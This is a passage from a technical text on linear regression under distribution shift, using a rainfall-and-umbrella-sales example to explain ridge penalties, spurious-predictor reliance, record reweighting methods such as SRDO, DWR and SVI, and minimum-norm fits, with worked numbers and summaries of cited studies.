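$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1.9 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.3075}\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & -0.95 \\ -0.95 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1.9 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.28 \\ 0.62 \end{pmatrix}.$$

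The penalty has moved about a third of the slope to umbrellas, even though the data identify the right weights. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) explains that ridge multiplies the component of the weights along each eigenvector by $e/(e+\lambda)$, where $e$ is the eigenvalue. The true weights are $(1,1) + (1,-1)$. Ridge keeps 95% of the component along $(1,1)$, which has eigenvalue 1.95, but only a third of the component along $(1,-1)$, which distinguishes rainfall from umbrellas and has eigenvalue 0.05.

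In distribution, the excess error of these weights is about 0.054. If rainfall and sales become independent, it is about 0.89. Other penalties give the following:

| λ | Weights $(w_c, w_s)$ | Excess error in distribution | Excess error if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | (1.83, 0.16) | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | (1.28, 0.62) | 0.054 | 0.89 |
| 0.31 | (1.00, 0.72) | 0.15 | 1.5 |
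| 1 | (0.71, 0.61) | 0.54 | 2.0 |
| 10 | (0.17, 0.16) | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The umbrella weight rises as λ increases to about 0.31, then falls because a very strong penalty pushes every weight towards zero. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the least-squares solution here, but if $s = c$ it would approach the minimum-norm solution $(1,1)$.

With unlimited data there is no reason to use a penalty in this example. The reason appears when records are few and the estimated weights are noisy. Suppose the yields have noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the table has $n$ records. Each component of the true weights, measured along an eigenvector of length 1, has a square of 2. The expected squared error of the ridge estimate along that eigenvector is then approximately

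$$\frac{2\lambda^2 + e\,\sigma^2/n}{(e+\lambda)^2} .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda = \sigma^2/(2n)$ for every eigenvalue. With 100 records and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the best λ is 0.005. Compared with no penalty, this value lowers the expected excess error in distribution from 0.0200 to 0.0191. It also lowers the error when the predictors are independent from 0.205 to 0.187, although the average weight on umbrellas rises from 0 to 0.09. Both errors fall because the penalty removes more random error than the consistent error it adds. A λ of 0.1, twenty times the best value for this table, raises the error when the predictors are independent to 0.92.

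Larsson and Wallin show that the shrinkage of a yes-or-no predictor's effect depends on how common a "yes" is. If the predictors are uncorrelated and unscaled, ridge with λ = 0.1 preserves 71% of the effect of an event that occurs in half the records, but only 9% of the effect of one that occurs in 1% of them. Dividing each predictor by its standard deviation removes this difference for ridge, but the lasso requires dividing by the variance. Both rescalings make the estimates noisier.

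### How much a penalised fit relies on spurious predictors

Bombari and Mondelli extend this analysis to regressions with hundreds of predictors. In the example of rainfall and umbrellas, their measure of reliance from the first section equals the umbrella weight times the covariance of sales with yield. For the ridge fit with λ = 0.1, this is $0.62 \times 1.9 \approx 1.17$.

The measure also gives a lower bound on the error when causal and spurious predictors become independent. Suppose the model's output and the noise-free outcome both have mean 0 and variance 1, and call the reliance $C$. Because the measure redraws the causal predictors, the original outcome is independent of the outcome for the new draw. The squares of the output's correlations with these two outcomes therefore add up to at most 1, so the error is at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1-C^2}$, which is 0.4 when $C = 0.6$.

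When the data matrix has full column rank, least squares without a penalty returns the true weights plus a linear function of the noise. The noise averages to zero over repeated tables, so the average reliance is also zero. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.999, one table gave umbrellas a weight of −0.7 and another gave them 0.7, so the average reliance over those two tables is zero. When $s = c$, the data matrix does not have full column rank, so this result does not apply.

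Bombari and Mondelli's Theorem 1 covers $\lambda > 0$, for normally distributed predictors whose number grows in proportion to the number of records. The reliance is then close to

$$\beta'\,\Sigma\,(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1} P\,\Sigma\beta ,$$

where $P$ sets the entries for causal predictors to zero. The product $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\beta$ is the ridge solution for unlimited data with penalty τ, and $P\Sigma\beta$ lists the covariances of the spurious predictors with the outcome. The formula thus multiplies each spurious weight by the matching covariance and adds up the results, just as for umbrellas. The shortage of records enters only through τ, which solves

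$$\lambda = \tau\left(1 - \frac1n \operatorname{tr}\big[(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big]\right),$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The bracket is less than 1, so τ is larger than λ. A finite table acts like a stronger penalty. With 800 predictors and 2,000 records, τ is at most 1.67 times λ.

How far the spurious predictors depart from the causal ones also matters, and the Schur complement measures this. Writing $x$ for the causal group and $z$ for the spurious group, it is

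$$S = \Sigma_{zz} - \Sigma_{zx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\Sigma_{xz} ,$$

the covariance left in the spurious group after the best linear prediction from the causal group. For umbrellas it is $1-\rho^2$, the variance of the part of sales that rainfall doesn't predict. If the causal predictors are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the true weights have length 1, one of Bombari and Mondelli's bounds becomes

$$|C| \le \tau\,\frac{m - q}{q} ,$$

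where $m$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{zz}$ and $q$ the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. With ρ = 0.95 and a true rainfall weight of 1, the bound is 0.093 at τ = 0.01, close to the actual reliance of 0.077. At τ = 0.1 it is much looser, 0.93 against 0.29.

The bound grows with $m$, which is large when the spurious group varies mostly along a few directions, as a uniform image background does. Bombari and Mondelli call such features simple. As in the change of units, a direction with high variance needs only small weights, so using it adds little to the penalty.

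### Why tuning on similar data favours some reliance

A small penalty reduces the error from noise in proportion to λ but adds error only in proportion to $\lambda^2$. The in-distribution error therefore falls at first, and the best λ is above zero. Reliance starts at zero and rises in proportion to λ. In the umbrella example, it keeps rising until λ reaches 0.31, and the best λ for 100 records is well below that, at 0.005.

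Bombari and Mondelli prove that this order holds more generally if the causal predictors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and there are enough records. Reliance cannot start to fall until τ reaches the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement, which is at least the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. With enough records, the in-distribution error is already rising by then.

For strongly collinear predictors, however, the number of records that their sufficient condition requires grows roughly as the inverse cube of the smallest eigenvalue. With the default covariance and noise in their simulations, the condition requires about 230,000 records, but the default sample was 2,000. The simulations still show the same pattern, so the condition is probably much stricter than necessary.

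Those simulations used 400 causal and 400 spurious predictors, all normally distributed. As λ increased around 0.1, test error fell while reliance on the spurious predictors rose, peaking near λ = 1. With λ fixed at 1, reliance rose as the largest eigenvalue of the spurious group increased, and fell as the Schur complement increased.

The second set of experiments used a version of Color-MNIST with 1,000 coloured images of handwritten zeros and ones. In about 93% of the training images, zeros were blue and ones were red. The digit's shape was the causal predictor, and its colour was the spurious one. Reliance on colour again rose over a range of λ in which the test error fell, and it peaked near λ = 10.

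For the third, Bombari and Mondelli took 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10. They treated the central 22 by 22 pixels as causal and the border as spurious, and added random noise to the border to make its pattern less simple. With more noise, the model relied less on the border and had a higher in-distribution test error. This result fits the theory but does not isolate the effect of simplicity, because independent noise also makes the border harder to predict from the centre. The split between causal and spurious pixels is also only approximate, since part of a large boat may lie in the border.

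### Why a very wide model acts as if penalised

Bombari and Mondelli also trained a two-layer neural network and found that it relied substantially on spurious predictors even with almost no penalty, contrary to the result for linear regression. To explain this, they analysed a random-features model. Each unit in this model applies a curved function, the activation, to a randomly weighted combination of the predictors, and training adjusts only the weights on the units' outputs.

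The fit depends on how similar each pair of records is, measured by multiplying their outputs at each unit and averaging over all units. Each unit's output can be split into a linear part and a curved remainder. The linear parts reproduce the similarity between records in the original predictors. For two different records, the products of the curved remainders nearly cancel in the average, but the products of a record's remainders with themselves do not. The remainders therefore act almost like a ridge penalty, adding nearly the same constant to every diagonal entry of the similarity matrix and almost nothing elsewhere.

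Theorem 2 in their paper states that with far more units than records, the model's predictions approach those of a linear ridge regression with penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{p}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{p}{N\mu_1^2}\,\lambda ,$$

where $p$ is the number of original predictors, $N$ the number of units, and $\mu_1^2$ and $\tilde\mu^2$ the sizes of the linear and curved parts of the activation. Even at λ = 0, the first term remains. With 800 predictors and 2,000 records, it was about 0.05 for the common tanh activation, and the model relied on the spurious group. For an activation that was almost linear it was about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero. The theorem also covers test data whose predictors have a different covariance, so it applies after a collinearity shift.

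### When a penalty moves the weights the right way

A penalty can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature. In the earlier soil example with ρ = 0.999, a small unrecorded difference in soil gave least-squares weights of $(-0.24,\ 2.24)$ even with unlimited data. A ridge penalty of 0.01 changes these to about $(0.88,\ 1.11)$. If rainfall and sales then become independent, the excess error is 2.5 with the ridge weights, compared with 10 with the least-squares weights. Ridge pulls the weights towards an even split, so it helps when the even split is closer to the true weights than the least-squares solution is.

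Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, report a similar benefit in a study of the language model Llama-2-7B. They used regression to predict people's years of birth from the 4,096 numbers in the model's internal state after it reads a person's name. To test whether the fitted direction affected the model's predictions, they replaced one person's value along that direction with another's and measured how far the predicted decade moved towards the second person's.

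With 8,000 names, least squares fitted the birth years best, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for ridge. But replacing values along the least-squares direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no replacement. Replacing them along the ridge direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction optimised for such replacements. Least squares divides each direction's covariance with the target by that direction's variance, so a tiny accidental covariance receives a large weight if the variance is small enough. Ridge prevents this by adding a constant to the variance before dividing.

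Stronger penalties improved the results only up to a point, then made them worse. Emneby and colleagues also chose λ using the outcomes of the replacement experiments, which the regression data don't contain. They note that their argument doesn't guarantee that ridge finds the direction the model uses. It found a good one here because that direction had high variance. The difference between rainfall and umbrellas has low variance, so the same penalty removes the true signal along with the noise.

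### The best penalty after a shift, and why it can be negative

In the umbrella example, the best λ was $\sigma^2/(2n)$ both before and after the relation changed. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove more generally that if the true weights are drawn at random with no preferred direction, the best penalty is the same for every test covariance. Tuning on data from the old source therefore also works for the new one. The weights $(2,0)$ behave this way because they have equal components along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Real weights may have unequal components, and Timmermans and Alvarez find that the best λ depends on how the true weights line up with the eigenvectors.

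Patil and colleagues find that, for fixed true weights, the best ridge penalty λ can be negative. A negative λ rewards large weights, and the ridge formula still gives an answer as long as λ is not too far below zero. If only the distribution of the predictors changes, the best λ is never negative with fewer predictors than records, but it can be with more, because the minimum-norm fit then already shrinks the weights. That fit misses any part of the true weights that lies outside the directions in the records. A negative penalty offsets some of the shrinkage but makes the fit noisier, so it helps when the noise is low and the test data vary mostly along the direction of the true weights.

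If the effect of the predictors on the outcome also changes, the best ridge penalty can be negative even with plenty of records. Suppose rainfall has variance 1 and a slope of 2 in the training data, but the slope is 4 where the model is used. Ridge regression on rainfall alone gives a weight of $2/(1+\lambda)$, which equals 4 at $\lambda = -0.5$.

Patil and colleagues also tested the idea by predicting the values of handwritten digits from images, with some digits removed from the test set. The best λ was 1.03 with no digits removed, 0.48 without the fours, 0 without the threes and fours, and −0.48 without the twos, threes and fours. Finding these values required the shifted test data, and the paper offers no method for choosing λ without that data.

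When $s = c$, no value of λ corrects the umbrella model. The ridge weights are $\frac{2}{2+\lambda}\,(1,1)$, so changing λ scales both weights equally and never shifts weight from umbrellas to rainfall.

### Minimum-norm fits with more predictors than records

A regression with more predictors than records can fit every noisy outcome exactly and still predict well. This is called benign overfitting. It occurs when a few directions in the data have high variance and a great many have low variance. The fit spreads the noise thinly over the low-variance directions, where it hardly affects predictions. If the data distribution shifts so that those directions vary more, the noise can make predictions worse.

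Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, derive how the error from noise changes. If there are $k$ strong directions and the weak ones have an effective number $R$, this error is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R} \quad\text{before the shift and}\quad \alpha\,\frac{k}{n} + \beta\,\frac{n}{R} \quad\text{after it,}$$

where α and β here are the factors by which the shift multiplies the variance along the strong and the weak directions. In one of their simulations, $n = 60$, $k = 10$, α = 2 and β = 0.1. With 100 predictors and equally strong weak directions, $R$ is 90, and the expression falls from 0.83 to 0.40, so predictions improve after the shift. With 1,000 predictors it rises from 0.23 to 0.34. The same shift can help one model and harm another that differs only in its number of predictors.

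Blurring CIFAR-10 test images reduced the variance along weak directions and improved the accuracy of minimum-norm fits, while adding noise did the opposite. Mallinar and colleagues assume in their theory that the shift leaves the principal directions unchanged. This did not hold for the photographs, but the results still followed the predicted pattern.

Tang, Wu and colleagues drop that assumption in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024). They prove that minimum-norm and ridge fits keep their accuracy if the true weights lie mostly along the strong directions, the shift along those directions is limited, and the test data are no larger overall along the weak directions than the training data were. How the test data vary within the weak directions doesn't matter.

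When the test data vary a lot along the weak directions, ridge can do much worse. In one construction by Tang and colleagues, its excess error shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$ for any λ, so four times as many records can at best halve it. In the same setting, the excess error shrinks at a rate of $1/n$ for principal component regression, which finds the directions of highest variance and regresses on those alone. This method ignores the weak directions, so it has no noisy weights there for the shift to magnify.

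This guarantee also requires the true weights to lie along the strong directions, and in the rainfall and umbrella example they do not. With ρ = 0.95, the single strong direction is $(1,1)$, and principal component regression on it gives weights close to $(1,1)$ however many records there are. Its excess error is 0.1 on data from the same distribution and 2 if the predictors become independent. Ordinary least squares would approach the true weights, $(2,0)$, with enough of the same records.

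## Reweighting data or dropping predictors when there is only one biased dataset

When a linear model has the wrong form, adding more records of the same kind does not remove the error, but reweighting the existing records sometimes does. Reweighting gives more influence to the rare seasons in which rainfall is high and sales are low, or the reverse, so that the two are no longer correlated in the reweighted data.

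Each record gets a record weight ω, and the fit minimises

$$\operatorname{avg}\big[\omega\,(y - w_c c - w_s s)^2\big].$$

A record with ω = 10 counts as much as ten ordinary ones. The record weights average 1 and affect only the fitting.

In the example where the harvest levels off in wet seasons, $y = 2c - 0.3\,(c^2-1)$, with normally distributed rainfall $c$. In 90% of seasons sales level off too, with $s = c - 0.1\,(c^2-1)$. In the other 10%, promotions make sales independent of rainfall, with the same overall distribution. Least squares with unlimited data gives rainfall and sales weights of about $(1.77, 0.26)$, because sales capture some of the curvature that a linear fit in rainfall misses. If the promotion seasons get ω = 10 and the rest get 0, rainfall and sales are independent in the reweighted data, and the fit gives $(2, 0)$. Compared with the unweighted fit, its squared error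 is 0.014 higher on data from the old source, but 0.12 lower if sales become independent of rainfall.

### Estimating the record weights with a classifier

An analyst seldom knows which seasons had promotions. Shen and colleagues, whose bound on model error appeared earlier, propose a way to estimate the record weights from the predictor columns alone. They call it the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator, or SRDO, and it has four steps:

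1. Build a second table by drawing each column's values at random from the original column, separately for each column. The rainfall of one season then stands next to the sales of another, which breaks the relation between them but keeps each predictor's own distribution.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability $p$ that a row comes from the shuffled table and not the real one.
3. Give each real row the odds $p/(1-p)$ as its record weight, and divide by the average so that the record weights have mean 1.
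4. Fit the regression by weighted least squares.

The odds work because they measure how much more common a combination is in the shuffled table than in the real one. In the example, the combinations found in promotion seasons are ten times as common after shuffling. If the tables are equally large, a good classifier gives these combinations a probability of 10/11 of coming from the shuffled table, so the odds are 10. An ordinary season lies exactly on the sales curve, where shuffled rows almost never fall, so its odds are close to 0. These odds are the record weights used above.

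### Less bias, more noise

After reweighting, Shen and colleagues' estimate of the total error in the slopes, previously $\delta/\gamma + \sigma/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, becomes

$$\frac{\delta}{\tilde\gamma} + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\operatorname{avg}(\omega^2)}}{\tilde\gamma\,\sqrt n},$$

where δ still bounds the model error and $\tilde\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the reweighted covariance matrix. For standardised predictors it approaches 1 as the correlations disappear, so the first term shrinks. The second term usually grows, because a few records now carry most of the influence.

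Reweighting reduces the effective sample size to $n/\operatorname{avg}(\omega^2)$. In the example, $\operatorname{avg}(\omega^2)$ is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, so 1,000 seasons count as 100. If the yield noise has variance 1, the standard error of the umbrella weight is about 0.11, well below the error of 0.26 that reweighting removes. With only 100 seasons, ten of them with promotions, the standard error is about 0.34, and reweighting is more likely to hurt than help.

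The method also needs overlap, meaning that the training data contain every combination of predictor values in reasonable numbers. Shen and colleagues prove that suitable record weights exist if the density of the data, compared with a uniform spread over all combinations, stays between two positive limits. When $s = c$ in every row, no combination with $s \ne c$ occurs at all. The reweighted error is

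$$\operatorname{avg}(\omega c^2)\,(w_c + w_s - 2)^2,$$

which is zero along the same line of solutions as before. A perfect classifier would give every real row odds of 0.

Reweighting fails in the same way if we remove the promotions from the example above. Sales then follow their curve in every season, and $y = -c + 3s$ holds exactly in every record. This fit stays exact however much we count each record, so the regression weights remain $(-1, 3)$.

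Normally distributed predictors do have some records everywhere, but too few in the corners. For two of them with correlation ρ, the record weights that make them independent have an average square of

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}$$

in the full distribution. This is 1.4 at ρ = 0.4 and infinite from ρ = 0.5 upwards, where the error formula no longer guarantees anything. A real classifier produces finite odds because it smooths over the extremes, which leaves some of the correlation in place.

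### Testing SRDO on simulated data and house prices

Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on ten normally distributed predictors in correlated pairs, with noise of variance 1. They trained the model at one level of correlation and tested it at many. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over the test sets.

| Training correlation | Records | Least squares | SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.173 | 1.141 |
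| 0.7 | 1,000 | 1.261 | 1.130 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1.476 | 1.225 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 1.382 | 1.385 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 1.613 | 1.384 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 1.574 | 1.269 |

With 1,000 records and a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the error across test sets also fell, from 0.213 to 0.065. With 500 records, SRDO gave no improvement, and its summed error in the weights was 3.42, against 3.24 for least squares. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the extra noise.

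There is a difficulty with this simulation, however. The paper describes the misspecification term as $b(x) = v \cdot x$, where $v$ is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalue. This term is linear in the predictors, so the outcome is

$$y = (\beta + v)\cdot x + \varepsilon ,$$

and a linear model has exactly the right form, with weights $\beta + v$. Any record weights that depend only on the predictors leave the expected fit at $\beta + v$. Weighted and unweighted fits should therefore converge to the same weights, and reweighting should only add noise.

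The least-squares results are consistent with this reading. If $v$ has length 1, the absolute values of its ten entries sum to at most $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. With 10,000 records, the summed error of least squares, measured from β, was 3.17. Noise can account for only about 0.18 of that, so $v$ must contribute nearly 3. Noise that averages to zero cannot lower the average summed error below the contribution of $v$, yet SRDO's reported error is 2.76. The simulation as described cannot produce that number, so the code probably used a different term.

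If the test data also contained the term $v \cdot x$, then the coefficients $\beta + v$ would be correct there too, and least squares would have an error close to 1 at every test correlation. An error of 1.476 implies that the term changed or vanished. Such a change in how the predictors relate to the outcome cannot be detected from the training predictors. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that removing collinearity caused the improvement.

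Shen and colleagues also tested SRDO on real data, the prices of houses sold in King County, Washington, between May 2014 and May 2015. They trained on homes built from 1900 to 1919, using 16 predictors such as floor area and number of bathrooms, and tested on homes from six construction periods up to 2015. SRDO did about as well as the other methods on the first two periods and better on the last four. Errors rose for all methods as the houses got newer. The result is encouraging, but changing correlations are only one possible reason for the rise. Buyers may also value an extra bathroom differently in a new house than in a century-old one.

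### Removing correlations directly

*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, by Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, introduces Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), which doesn't use a classifier. DWR searches for record weights that bring the covariance of every pair of predictors close to zero. It alternates between adjusting the record weights and the regression coefficients, and limits the average squared record weight to keep a few records from dominating. Both steps lower the same weighted error, so DWR can also reduce that error by giving less weight to records that the model fits badly. SRDO can't do this because its record weights don't depend on the outcome.

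Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose again that umbrellas double as sunshades, so that $s = c^2 - 1$, and that the harvest levels off as before. Rainfall and sales are already uncorrelated, so DWR has nothing to correct, but least squares gives sales a weight of −0.3 because they match the curve missing from the linear model. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires independence, and suggest adding covariances between powers of the predictors. That would not help here either, because sales are an exact function of rainfall and so there is no overlap.

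The omitted term in their simulations is nonlinear, the product of three causal predictors, so the objection to Shen and colleagues' simulation does not apply. They created a spurious association by keeping records mainly where one non-causal predictor was close to the expected outcome. With 2,000 records and ten predictors, DWR reduced the error in the spurious weights from 0.332 to 0.077. Average test error fell from 0.514 to 0.473, and its standard deviation across test sets fell from 0.090 to 0.012. Ridge and the lasso did slightly worse than least squares. With 40 predictors and a somewhat weaker association, DWR barely reduced the error in the spurious weights, from 0.661 to 0.606.

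DWR did worse than the other methods when the test data had a spurious association similar to that in training, and much better when the association was reversed. The same pattern appeared when Kuang and colleagues predicted air pollution from weather in ten American states. They trained on one state, and DWR did better than the other methods only in states whose weather was different enough from that state's. However, they chose DWR's settings using data from four states, so they did not quite test what can be done with only one biased dataset.

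### Keeping the correlations that do no harm

Both methods try to decorrelate all the predictors, including causal ones that are correlated with each other. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* that this wastes records. If spring and summer rainfall both affect the harvest, they need to be decorrelated only from umbrella sales, not from each other.

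Their method, Sparse Variable Independence (SVI), first weights the records as DWR does, then fits a model with a penalty on the number of predictors. This fit estimates the probability that each predictor belongs in the model. The next round of weighting places less emphasis on decorrelating pairs of predictors that probably both belong. After several rounds of weighting and fitting, SVI refits the model using only the selected predictors.

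Yu and colleagues tested SVI with the same kind of omitted product, but with correlations of 0.9 among the causal predictors. These are the average test errors:

| Records | Least squares | DWR | SRDO | SVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.435 | 0.586 | 0.601 | 0.356 |
| 1,500 | 0.411 | 0.565 | 0.611 | 0.369 |
| 2,000 | 0.428 | 0.421 | 0.433 | 0.357 |

With 1,000 or 1,500 records, the two older methods did worse than no reweighting at all. DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual sample size. SVI avoids much of this loss, but it depends on early estimates of which predictors belong in the model. Yu and colleagues give experimental evidence, but no proof, that its iterations converge.

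They also note that a simulation needs some misspecification to show any benefit from reweighting. Without it, least squares finds the right predictors by itself, so reweighting has no bias to remove and can only make the estimates noisier.

*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization (2021)* describes which predictors such methods can identify under ideal conditions. It defines the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of predictors that gives the same expected outcome as all of them together. If the record weights make all predictors independent, a weighted regression gives any predictor outside this set a coefficient of zero. A predictor inside the set is guaranteed a nonzero coefficient only for some choice of such weights. For instance, if yield depended on $c^2$ alone, a straight line fitted to symmetrically distributed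 rainfall would have a slope of zero, even though rainfall affects yield.

When $s = c$, the minimal set is not unique, because either rainfall or umbrella sales alone gives the full expected yield. Yu and colleagues state that uniqueness requires a positive density for every combination of predictors, which is again the overlap condition.

### Dropping the spurious predictor

Deleting the umbrella column solves the original problem because promotions can then no longer affect the forecasts. But nothing in the table favors deleting that column over deleting rainfall, so someone has to know which predictor is spurious. This is often easier to know than the size of any effect.

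Dropping a spurious predictor can still make predictions worse on data like the training data. One reason is that the causal predictor may be measured with error. In the earlier example of the inaccurate rain gauge, with ρ = 0.99, umbrella sales serve as a second measurement of the rain, and dropping them doubles the excess error from about 0.04 to 0.08.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, find another reason, which applies even when every measurement is exact. It arises in over-parameterised regression, where there are fewer records than predictors and the program returns the minimum-norm solution. In their smallest example, recast here as weather, $c_1$ is spring rainfall, $c_2$ is summer rainfall, and

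$$y = 2c_1 + 2c_2, \qquad s = c_1 + \alpha c_2 .$$

The only season on record had $c_1 = 1$ and an average summer, $c_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without sales, the minimum-norm solution predicts $2c_1$ and ignores summer rain, which never varied in the data. With sales, splitting the slope gives a smaller norm, and the model predicts $c_1 + s$. As long as sales keep following the rain, this equals

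$$2c_1 + \alpha c_2 .$$

Because shoppers respond to summer rainfall, including sales gives the model a weight of α on it. If α = 1, the model's error on summer rainfall is 1 with sales and 2 without, so dropping sales quadruples the average squared error. If α = 5, the error with sales is 3, so dropping sales helps. Including sales gives better predictions whenever α is between 0 and 4, but the single record contains no information about α.

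Dropping a predictor can also improve forecasts in some places and harm them in others. In a version with a third predictor, autumn rainfall, the yield is $2c_1 + 2c_2 + 2c_3$ and sales are $c_1 + 2c_2 - 2c_3$. From a single season in which only spring rain varied, the model with sales effectively learns weights of $(2, 2, -2)$ on the three rainfall predictors, and the model without sales learns $(2, 0, 0)$. Dropping sales therefore harms forecasts where summer rain varies most and improves them where autumn rain varies most. Khani and Liang's text reverses these two cases, but their general formula agrees with the weights.

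All this assumes that sales still depend on the weather in the same way, which a promotion would change. Khani and Liang prove that removing the spurious predictor always lowers the worst-case error over a wide enough range of changes in that predictor.

They found the same trade-off in a neural network trained on 1,000 celebrity photographs to detect lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33% to 59% among people who wore earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95% to 84% among those who wore both. When they set the earrings feature to its least favourable value for each photograph, the model that used it was only 66.7% accurate. In another dataset, of paired handwritten-digit images, the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as they added training data.

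Unlabelled records, which list the predictors but not the outcome, can recover the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang use the model with sales to predict yields for many unlabelled seasons, then train a model without sales on the real and predicted yields together. In the linear example, the new model learns to predict $2c_1 + \alpha c_2$ from rainfall alone, so later promotions do not affect it. It copies the weight α even if α is far from the true value of 2. For the celebrity photographs, this method raised the accuracy of the model without earrings from 82.5% to 83.2%.

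### Using unlabelled inputs from the new setting

Sometimes an analyst has rainfall and sales figures from the new district before its first harvest. These figures show how the relation between the predictors has changed, and so which errors in the weights will matter there. *Out of the Ordinary* (Eyre, Creager and colleagues, 2023) uses them to adjust a fitted regression. For each direction along which the new inputs vary (each eigenvector of the new data), the method either keeps the fitted weights' component along it or sets that component to zero.

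Write $e$ for such a direction, with length 1, and $\tau$ for the variance of the new inputs along it. If the fit uses the right model, keeping the component adds an expected squared error of

$$V = \tau \operatorname{Var}(\hat w \cdot e),$$

which comes from noise in the fitted weights $\hat w$. Setting the component to zero removes this error but adds

$$B = \tau\,(\beta \cdot e)^2 ,$$

the effect of ignoring the true weights β along that direction. The noise term becomes large when the new data vary strongly in a direction that hardly varied in training, which Eyre and colleagues call spectral inflation. The best rule is to drop the component whenever $V$ is at least as large as $B$.

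The new inputs and the training data give an estimate of $V$, but $B$ depends on the unknown true weights. Eyre and colleagues estimate $B$ by substituting the fitted weights for the true ones, and drop the component if this estimate is below a fixed multiple of $V$ (3.84 for a confidence level of 95%). This amounts to an ordinary significance test, which drops a component unless its fitted effect is clearly different from zero.

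The test can discard a real effect. Suppose the agronomist has 1,000 training records with ρ = 0.999 and noise of variance 1, and the correlation in the new district is −0.5. Along the direction that separates rainfall from sales, $V$ is 1.5 and $B$ is 3, so keeping the component would be better. But the fitted component has a mean of 1.41 and a standard error of 1, so it fails the test in about 71% of training tables. The adjusted weights are then close to $(1,1)$, with an excess error of about 3, twice the expected error of the unadjusted fit.

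Eyre and colleagues' simulation shows both outcomes. They trained on two predictors, the second of which barely varied, and tested on data in which the second varied far more than the first. When the outcome depended almost entirely on the first predictor, the adjustment reduced the total squared error from about 2.5 million to 2.8. When it depended almost entirely on the second, the error fell only to 159,000, the same as for principal component regression, which ignores the second predictor. When the training and test data had the same distribution, the adjustment did not change the least-squares fit, but principal component regression lost accuracy.

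If $s = c$ throughout the training data, the method cannot detect the problem. Its theory assumes that the new inputs vary only in directions that also varied in training, and a season with $s \ne c$ breaks that assumption. The minimum-norm weights $(1,1)$ have no component along $(1,-1)$, so the estimates of $V$ and $B$ are both zero and the weights do not change. The rainfall and sales figures from the new district would be the same whether the true weights were $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ or $(0,2)$.

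## Hidden common causes, effects of the outcome, and what several environments can settle

As noted earlier, a predictor that is an effect of the outcome, or shares a hidden cause with it, biases least squares however many records there are. Take the farmers who spend part of a good harvest on umbrellas. Write $x_1$ for rainfall, with variance 1, and $x_2$ for umbrella sales after the harvest. To keep the numbers small, one unit of rain now adds one unit of yield:

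$$y = x_1 + n_1, \qquad x_2 = y + n_2 .$$

The noise $n_1$, from pests and seed quality, has variance 1, and the noise $n_2$ in sales has variance $v$. Both are independent of rainfall and of each other.

Rainfall predicts all of the yield except $n_1$. Sales contain a clue to $n_1$, because $x_2 - x_1 = n_1 + n_2$, and the best linear estimate of $n_1$ from this sum is the fraction $1/(1+v)$ of it. Least squares with unlimited data therefore gives

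$$\hat y = x_1 + \frac{x_2 - x_1}{1+v} = \frac{v}{1+v}\,x_1 + \frac{1}{1+v}\,x_2 ,$$

with an average squared error of $v/(1+v)$. At $v = 1$ both weights are 0.5 and the error is 0.5, compared with 1 for rainfall alone. On data from the same source, the model with sales really is the better one.

Suppose an aid programme starts giving umbrellas to farmers with poor harvests, so that $x_2 = -y + n_2$. The fitted model's error is then $x_1 + 1.5\,n_1 - 0.5\,n_2$, so its mean squared error is $1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5$. Predicting from rainfall alone still gives a mean squared error of 1, and predicting an average harvest every year gives 2.

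The usual warnings about collinearity do not apply here, because the correlation between the predictors is only 0.58 and the variance inflation factor is 1.5. With 10,000 records, the standard error of the umbrella weight is about 0.005, a hundredth of the weight. More records would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.5.

### A unique weight with several possible causes

The data identify the umbrella regression weight of 0.5, which is the difference in average yield between seasons that had the same rainfall but differed by one unit in umbrella sales. The causal effect of umbrella sales is the change in yield if someone raised sales by one unit. That effect is zero here, but the data do not identify it.

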